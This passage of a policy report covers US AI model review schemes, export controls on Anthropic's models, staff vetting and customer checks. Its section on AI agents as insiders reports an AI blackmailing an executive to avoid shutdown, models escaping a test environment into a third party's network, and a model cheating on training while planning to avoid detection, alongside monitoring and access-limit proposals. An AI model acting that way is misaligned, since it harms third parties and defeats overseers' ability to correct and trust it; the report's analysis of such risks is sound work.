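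The argument for keeping at least the test questions secret is stronger, because developers who knew them could train on them, and their scores would then mean little. The gap between V4's results on public and private tests suggests that this is a practical concern. But this concern doesn't justify hiding the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published its export-control thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

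De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She wants developers to know in advance whether a model is covered, how long the review can last, and how to appeal. She also wants the public to learn at least how many models the government reviewed and what the outcomes were. If the review period runs out, she proposes that the developer be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

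Critics say the system is already a licensing regime, and their evidence comes mostly from June, before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access for 19 days, by De Mooy's count. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI was hardly free to refuse the government's request.

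The Center is a left-leaning think tank, and Conner wrote both its article and the one in Lawfare, so the two count as one opinion. But Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, makes much the same complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence, and that the administration would therefore refuse any request for public release until it had a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since OpenAI got its approval within weeks, but the standard that GPT-5.6 met is not public.

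The critics are right that for a few weeks in June, the government in effect decided when two companies could offer their best models to the public, whatever the order said about licensing. That may have been justified, and even the Center concedes that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It is harder to say whether the government still has this control, because it publishes neither the rules nor the outcomes. A company could settle the question by refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, but none is publicly known to have done so.

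Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The exemption reduces this disadvantage for open-source developers, but it doesn't cover a small company building a closed model, which would have to guess what the NSA is looking for.

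The same lack of rules affects the choice of trusted partners. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can repair its systems before hackers get a comparable model, while a competitor without access has to wait. Partners also need vetting, since each is another place the model could leak from.

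The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. However, their reliance on government funding might make them slow to contradict the NSA.

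A buyer can't do much with the result of the government's 30-day review. If a vendor advertises that its model has completed the review, an official in another agency learns that the NSA examined the model's hacking ability, but not whether the model translates reliably, handles personal data safely or has been tampered with.

### The American AI Security Act and the AI Accord

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to replace the voluntary scheme with a mandatory one. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA conduct the reviews, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to submit covered models before first releasing them and again after substantially modifying them. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

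The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That is close to the default De Mooy proposed. It protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

The bill would also give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, while the executive order mentions only access to the model. Judging by the auditing experiment, an evaluator trying to find a hidden objective needs training information most. The reviews would still focus on dangerous abilities, so the NSA might hold evidence of tampering that nobody is assigned to look for. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government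 reviews. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would meet part of that objection, since they already do classified work.

The AI Accord instead leaves testing to the companies. Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four promises. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

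Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), which notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The accord had no timetable at first, but on December 3 the White House and the six companies agreed on some dates, CNA reported. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

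| Scheme | Who tests | Who decides | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The developer | Voluntary changes to the model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, using classified benchmarks | The NSA Director decides whether a model is covered; formally, the developer decides on release | Nothing specified, though officials can ask for a delay or use other laws |
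| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The NSA | The NSA makes recommendations under Commerce Department rules | Generally no deployment until the developer carries them out, unless the government misses its deadline |
| AI Accord | The company and an auditor it hires | The company, under a board committee | A promise to fix the problem, with no stated penalty |

The accord's weak point is that each company hires its own auditor. Listed companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to published standards and can face penalties for signing off false accounts. The companies in the accord have agreed to meet to develop standards, but for now two auditors could examine similar models and mean different things by a good result. A government customer could improve this somewhat by requiring the auditor's full report as a condition of the contract and insisting that the audit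 cover the version of the model it is buying.

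## Vetting people and AI agents with inside access

Someone who works on a model can steal or alter it even after it has passed every test. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to check their staff for foreign ties unless those staff do classified work. The closest requirement is an export rule about what foreign employees may see. The rule became much more prominent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company's foreign staff needed a licence to use its two newest models.

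### The deemed-export rule

*§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A company needs a licence for it only if it would need one to send the same information to that country.

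Suppose an engineer grew up in China, moved to Canada and became a Canadian citizen. Under the Commerce rule she counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for military technology, known as ITAR, count every citizenship a person has held, so under ITAR she also counts as Chinese.

The Commerce rule doesn't apply to people with green cards, or to refugees and others whom immigration law protects. BIS's *Deemed Exports* also exempts fundamental research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. For anyone else who needs a licence, BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The company sends the person's passport, visa and résumé, including any military service and an explanation of every gap, along with an exact description of what the person will see. BIS approves the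 licence if it finds no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and the company accepts conditions such as a yearly report on the person's visa and job.

This reporting is a poor way to find spies, although it resembles vetting. When an engineer gets a green card, the company uploads a copy and BIS ends the reporting, even though the engineer's family, debts and loyalties haven't changed. The rule doesn't cover American citizens.

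AI also makes controlled technology harder to locate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a model's answers can qualify as controlled technology. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon might receive controlled information as soon as the model gives a good answer, even if nobody has classified the model itself as a controlled item.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

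Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was limited to a small group of organisations for defending networks. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter about both from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter expressly covered deemed exports, so a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, could no longer use a model she might have helped build without a licence. It threatened criminal and civil penalties.

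Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly uses these letters to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence to deal with a particular Chinese customer. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about the risk that exports will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule covers particular countries, but the department also used it to require licences for Canadians and Germans. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011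 and 2014, all still on its website, had said that using cloud software this way was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS the power to control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic could have separated American from foreign employees, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify the nationality of public users in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

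The letter gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

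Restricting Anthropic's foreign staff did little about this problem. The researchers had shown what a customer could do, and an American hacker with an account could still try it after the letter. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier proposed barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, but left the proposal out of the June executive order because the industry objected.

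Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. In a June 26 letter, he let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter did not mention Fable, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable.

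*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on June 30, including for deemed exports. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these promises concerns Anthropic's employees. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so the company's foreign staff could lose access again with a few hours' notice.

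### Technology control plans and graded vetting

Arms makers, chip companies and universities have dealt with deemed export rules for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and how the organization keeps it from everyone else. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

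A chip company can keep its controlled drawings in one folder and log who opens it, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any folder. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would be very useful to an investigator but also worth stealing, since they would record what the company's best researchers were working on and what its unreleased models could do.

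The article's main proposal is to match the amount of vetting to the damage a person could do.

| What the person can reach | Level of vetting | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing controlled, as with most staff | List check | Immigration status; the person's name against government lists |
| Unreleased models; tests of hacking ability or of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Review of foreign contacts | Regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business and financial ties |
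| Raw model weights; the power to disable safeguards | Fullest review, then continuous vetting | Detailed questionnaire, the government's clearance criteria, and repeated checks after hiring |

The middle level borrows from ITAR, which in some cases lets a company share military technology with a foreign employee if it has screened the person for "substantive contacts" of this kind. Some staff will still need a licence, and ITAR has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests keeping those employees out of the weapons-related tests while letting them use models for other work.

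Grading vetting by level of access works only if staff can't reach material above their level. If thousands of engineers can open the repository that describes a secret project, the company gains little by closely vetting the thirty who run it. Companies also have secrets worth stealing besides model weights. The files Linwei Ding copied at Google described chips and data-centre software, so he might have received only a light check under a plan that reserved its strictest checks for people who handle weights.

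The SL5 Task Force has proposed a more demanding standard. "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. Just Security notes that the standard also grades vetting, monitoring and access. The first version concentrates on projects a company must start years ahead, such as secure buildings and special hardware, so that it could reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The task force concedes that private companies may need government help with some of this work.

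Continuous vetting means checking records throughout a person's employment. The government recently began relying on it for contractors with security clearances. Under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026), these contractors must submit an updated questionnaire every five years. According to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, automated checks between questionnaires have replaced scheduled reinvestigations. They produce about 1.13 alerts needing review per 100 people each quarter. If an AI company's staff were typical, 300 people at the highest clearance level would generate three or four alerts a quarter, which one security officer could handle. An alert means only that there is new information to review, which may be as minor as an unpaid bill.

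NSPM-11, the June memorandum, offers AI companies help with personnel vetting but doesn't promise that it will be quick. According to Jones, an initial Secret clearance takes an average of 92 days and an initial Top Secret clearance 205, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. A researcher with another job offer is unlikely to wait seven months, so a company would probably have to hire first and restrict the researcher's access until the check is finished.

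### Judging a person with SEAD-4

For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting federal security clearance criteria. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4, cover 13 subjects, from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, drugs and misuse of computers. An official considers them together under the "whole-person concept" and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

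Having foreign relatives doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The test under the foreign influence guideline is whether a contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, which depends partly on the country involved. Deep ties to the United States count in the person's favour.

Suppose two engineers both have parents in Shanghai. One calls them every Sunday, has told her employer, and has lived in California with her husband and children for 15 years. The other owns part of a company there and failed to declare it when asked. An official might have some concern about the first because someone could threaten her parents. The second has a foreign financial interest and concealed it, which SEAD-4 treats as serious in itself. A list of employees born in China would include both engineers without distinguishing between them.

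A private employer can't copy the whole document, because questions about drinking, sex or mental health could get it into legal trouble. The article instead proposes weighing foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The rule about doubt is also harsher than it sounds when nobody can check in China whether an engineer's story is true. A federal employee refused a clearance can get at least some review under an executive order, but an engineer whom a company quietly moves off a project may never learn that there was a decision.

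California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act gives employees some protection when an employer uses an outside agency's investigative report. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate.

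He is right about a candidate who is a spy, since the report would reveal what investigators had noticed. But an innocent candidate may need to see the report to discover that investigators have confused her with someone else, a real risk with a common name like Wei Zhang. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation on access, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either would help companies but make mistakes harder to correct, unless the employee could ask an independent reviewer to examine the evidence.

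### A hypothetical company with six spies

Staff screening, like the screening of research grants, is likely to flag mostly innocent people. Suppose an AI company has 6,000 staff, six of whom are spies, and its screening catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag about five spies and 120 innocent people. These numbers are invented, and six spies may be far too many or too few.

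The screening flags 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 spies and 0.02 × 5,994 ≈ 120 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are spies is therefore

4.8 / (4.8 + 120) ≈ 4%.

About one spy goes undetected. The company also has roughly 125 people to investigate, about 120 of whom have done nothing wrong. If the staff included only one spy, spies would make up less than 1% of the people investigated.

The table shows what happens when the company changes its method.

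| Method | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening of all 6,000 | 4.8 | 120 | 4% |
| Better evidence: wrong flags fall from 2% to 0.2% | 4.8 | 12 | 29% |
| Original screening, then a separate inquiry that confirms 90% of flagged spies and 5% of flagged innocents | 4.3 | 6 | 42% |
| Original screening of only the 300 people who can reach the weights, if three of the spies are among them | 2.4 | 6 | 29% |
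| The same 300, if spies are no more common there than elsewhere | 0.2 | 6 | 4% |
| Flagging all Chinese nationals, if there are 600 and four are spies | 4 | 596 | 0.7% |

A separate inquiry helps most, if it uses different evidence. If the screening flagged a man because his brother works for a Chinese ministry, the company learns nothing from an inquiry that flags him again for the same reason. Logs showing that he copied 400 files at midnight would be new evidence, and so would logs showing that he never opened anything outside his project.

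Narrower screening always examines fewer innocent people, but it makes each flag more reliable only if spies are concentrated in the group the company screens. It is reasonable to guess that they are concentrated among people with access to weights, since a foreign service would want someone with that access. The company would still need other protections against the three spies it didn't screen.

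Screening by nationality flags five times as many innocent people as the original screening and catches slightly fewer spies, even though the example assumes that Chinese nationals make up a tenth of the staff and two-thirds of the spies. Even if all six spies were Chinese nationals, 99% of the people flagged would be innocent.

As with the grants, a flag can justify a closer look, here a discreet one at someone's access records, but not a dismissal.

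### The dispute over foreign staff

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many can reach model weights directly or indirectly, and which jobs, if any, are closed to them. They wanted answers by May 26. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter.

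The letter makes much of the case for a ban without calling for one. The senators cite an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that Beijing pressures those abroad who work on frontier AI. They argue that stolen weights are worse than a stolen blueprint because the thief gets the finished product. They also use Ding's conviction as evidence, although the judge threw out the espionage part of it four months later.

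The argument about pressure is the strongest. An honest engineer may still have a mother in Nanjing, and studying the engineer's character won't show whether Chinese officials will use her to apply pressure. American investigators can't easily interview neighbours in China or trust the records there, so they have less evidence than they would for someone from Ohio. When one theft could cost billions of dollars, a company might reasonably decide that it can't resolve its doubts and should keep the person away from the model weights.

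But that reasoning applies to family ties, and nationality is only a rough guide to them. A naturalised American with parents in Nanjing is exposed to the same pressure, while a Chinese national whose whole family has moved to Vancouver may be much less exposed. The senators' own evidence is about ethnic Chinese people and people with relatives or money on the mainland. Many of them are US citizens, so a ban on Chinese nationals would miss them.

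*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes tighter controls on everyone who works on the most dangerous models, including federal vetting and clearances, but would leave most AI development unregulated. Applying the same rule to all staff seems fairer, but normally only US citizens can get a clearance, so in practice the proposal would exclude foreigners from those jobs unless the government created a new kind of clearance. Clearances would also give companies only limited reassurance. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen were both Americans with clearances. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) notes that Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while he was spying for Moscow, and that Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside FBI counterintelligence for more than two decades.

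The main drawback of stricter limits is lost talent. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

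These figures include people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and Americans who studied overseas, so a rule about foreign nationals would affect far fewer than 70%. No company has published its own numbers. But new recruits are the most likely to be on visas, and China is trying to attract the same researchers. A company that bars them loses their work, possibly to a Chinese competitor.

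In 1950 the US government took away the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, over alleged communist ties. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's ballistic missiles. His case shows how large the loss from excluding someone can be, but he was an exceptional scientist, so it doesn't show the typical loss.

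Later cases mostly show the harm done by acting on weak evidence. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors brought 59 charges over nuclear weapons data. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had held him. Under its China Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department charged academics including Gang Chen of MIT, whose case it dropped in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month and acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias.

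American investigators have also caught a real spy, Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security whom a jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. The FBI had lured him to Belgium in 2018, some months before the initiative began, with the help of a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation whom Xu had been cultivating. A company needs employees who are approached this way to report it, and they are less likely to do so if they think it will end their careers.

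The evidence supports strict checks on the few people who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards, regardless of nationality. Export licensing may bar Chinese nationals from some of those jobs anyway. The evidence doesn't support keeping all foreign staff away from frontier models, which the letter of June 12 briefly did, because nobody has shown that they account for enough of the theft to justify losing their work.

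### AI agents as possible insiders

Companies and agencies now give AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, much of the access that they vet people for. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) says that military staff can create agents that work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. A person can use an agent's access to spy. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel.

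Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, propose treating an AI agent as an insider risk. Under the government's usual definition, an insider has authorised access and uses it to cause harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", so it doesn't matter whether a model has intentions. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", and programmes that watch for a clerk who downloads too many files may therefore not cover an agent that does the same.

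The best-known evidence comes from a June 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. In similar set-ups, most of the 16 models tested sometimes attempted blackmail. The situations were staged and left the models few other options, and Graves notes that Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model.

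In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into a third party's network, although nobody had instructed them to. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) cited the incident in an August letter as a reason for the government to act. Because it was not staged as the blackmail experiment was, it is better evidence that an agent can misuse access in ways its owner did not intend, though it happened during a test and not in an agency's daily work.

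Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, compare agents with human insiders more cautiously. They note that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness and can be subverted by outsiders, but they expect only some ideas from personnel security to be useful. The table sorts the main ones.

| Measure for people | Counterpart for an AI agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Records of the training data and of who could change the model | Partly; the agency depends on the vendor for them |
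| Interview or polygraph | Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour; inspection of the model's internal activity | Yes, and testers can repeat them on copies |
| Periodic reinvestigation | New tests after each update or change of task | Yes |
| Access only to what the job requires | Permissions limited to the task | Yes |
| Questions about family, debt and allegiance | None | No |
| Fear of dismissal or prison | None | No |

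Perhaps three of SEAD-4's 13 subjects make sense for an AI agent: honesty, handling of protected information and use of computer systems. "Foreign influence" would have to mean something different, such as poisoned training data or an email with hidden instructions. A foreign service usually needs months to persuade a human employee to work for it, but a hijacked agent can start serving an attacker in the middle of one task and behave normally again in the next.

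Screening AI agents also involves different odds from screening employees. If six of an agency's 6,000 employees are spies, the other 5,994 are not. But 6,000 agents running the same model share the same weights, so if one has a hidden trigger, they all have it. Adding more copies doesn't reduce that risk. The agency could use models from different developers to check each other's work, although models trained on similar data may share some faults.

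Testers can pause AI agents, copy them and examine how they work inside, which is a great advantage for investigators. Graves describes a tool from Anthropic that translates part of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its output suggested that two Claude models recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity included ways of avoiding detection. An agency that read only the answers would have missed this, much as Ames's polygraphs misled the CIA. However, the translation is partial and may be wrong.

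Pistillo and colleagues recommend three measures:

1. Test each agent in the setting where it will work, with testers trying to provoke it into misusing its access.
2. Monitor it continuously, report attempts to misuse access, and block them promptly.
3. Limit what it can do, so that an agent which gets past the tests and the monitoring still can't cause serious harm.

They also want rules on which behaviour should lead to an agent losing its access. The third measure is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone correctly judging the model. An agent that summarises maintenance reports doesn't need to send email outside the agency or read personnel files, even if the officer using it may do both. The memo goes too far in calling the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable", because much of personnel vetting has no equivalent for a machine.

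Monitoring will produce false alarms here too. Suppose an agency's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. If the monitor catches nine of those ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its flags are right. A false alarm about an agent does much less harm than one about a person, who could lose a job over it. The software can hold the agent's action until somebody approves it.

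Graves wants each intelligence agency to appoint an AI counterintelligence officer with a clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand the test results. The officer would check which data each agent had used, which reports it had helped write, and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high. She worries less about theft than about an agent that leaves out an important report when sorting incoming intelligence. She accepts that most anomalies are ordinary mistakes. Most of these omissions will be too, and the officer will often be unable to tell them from deliberate ones.

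If an agency discovers that an AI agent has been distorting its summaries for six months, the vendor can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which judgements relied on those summaries and who acted on them. To do that, it needs a record, kept from the agent's first day, of what the agent read and which reports it helped to write.

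## Verifying who uses AI models and computing power

A company can interview its engineers and restrict its own AI agents, but it never meets most of its customers. AI companies have therefore borrowed the know-your-customer check that banks use against money launderers. The provider finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, then monitors whether its behaviour fits the answers. Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has also pushed data centres outside the United States to find out who is renting their advanced American chips.

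### How a know-your-customer check works

Suppose a small software company in Singapore wants a model that refuses fewer hacking requests, which it says it needs for testing its clients' systems. The provider first checks *identity* by looking the company up in the business register, asking a representative for a passport, and comparing the passport photograph with a live selfie. If everything matches, the provider knows that the company legally exists and that a real person with a genuine document applied on its behalf. It doesn't know who will use the account, because colleagues may share the login and some people lend their identity documents for money. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations, an analyst said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that they verify the organisation and not each user.

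The provider next checks who owns the customer, following the shareholders upwards until it reaches the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. The trail may stop at a shell company (one with no real business of its own) in a country that doesn't publish owners' names. The provider can then demand that the customer sign a declaration of who owns it. A dishonest customer will sign a false one, but the false statement makes it easier to close the account later.

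Even governments struggle to screen companies by ownership. In September 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, because listed firms could trade through unlisted subsidiaries. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the change that November, after trade talks with China. Even in force, a 50% test would miss an owner who controls a company with a smaller stake.

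Location is easier to check but proves less. Network and billing addresses show where a customer appears to be, but ordinary privacy software can change the network address, and a travelling employee can make an honest company look suspicious. Even a true address in Singapore doesn't show who controls the customer.

The provider mostly has to take the customer's word for its *purpose*. The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 also said they were doing defensive testing. But the provider can compare the stated purpose with the account's later activity through *continued monitoring*. If the Singapore company said it tests banks and then spends a month probing power stations, someone should ask why. Monitoring is the most useful step because it depends least on the customer's honesty, and it can catch an account that changes hands after the first check. It works only if the provider can see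 enough of the traffic, and it produces false alarms like those described earlier for distillation.

Resellers weaken all five steps. The provider checks the reseller, but the reseller's customers are the ones who use the model. A contract can require the reseller to check its customers and keep records, but the reseller earns money from every customer it accepts. An agency vetting an AI vendor should therefore ask how much of the vendor's traffic comes through resellers and whether the vendor can name the final customers.

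### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI don't require ID from every user. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine account reviews. An individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

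That list doesn't include the organisation's owners. In September 2025, however, Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't supply, such as China. To apply this rule to a customer that has given only a registration number, Anthropic has to trace the owners itself or ask the customer for more information.

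The company also accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. So even verifying every public user might not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for ID and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Biometric Update reports in *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* that OpenAI has also screened new sign-ups against international sanctions lists, using Persona, which also handles Anthropic's checks. This screening will stop a sanctioned person who signs up under his own name.

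OpenAI's 2025 check on organisations required one representative's ID for access to some new models and features. Heise's *AI access only with verification* reports that each person could verify only once in 90 days, which makes it harder to verify organisations in bulk. The reseller network Anthropic described had about 20,000 accounts. To get that many verified organisations within 90 days, a network would need 20,000 people willing to show their faces, though it could still do a lot with models that didn't require verification.

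The strictest checks are for security researchers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces refusals for approved customers who need to find and test software flaws. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members get fewer refusals from the models GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. The programme resembles the government's scheme to give trusted partners early access to models, except that OpenAI alone chooses the members.

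Individual members need a paid plan, an identity check and, since October 1, 2026, a physical security key. Nobody can copy the key's credentials to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in, and two people in different cities can't easily share an account. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Organisations apply separately, and those approved for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model must also connect from pre-approved network addresses.

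All this makes it harder to steal an account, but a hardware key can't show whether an approved researcher is working for someone else. OpenAI concedes in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, its application form for organisations, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### The rule on remote access to chips

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could rent them. BIS confirmed in June that it requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). The law was much less clear about Chinese companies using the same chips over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres would provide about 24%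 of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of that remote capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report.

The new rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, along with companies whose ultimate parent is there. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power:

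TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second at 8 bits, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The aggregate is the sum of this figure across all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, to pass the threshold.

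That is modest computing power for a large laboratory. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months. A Chinese company just below the line could therefore repeat a leading Chinese training run from 2024, though it could not easily match today's largest runs.

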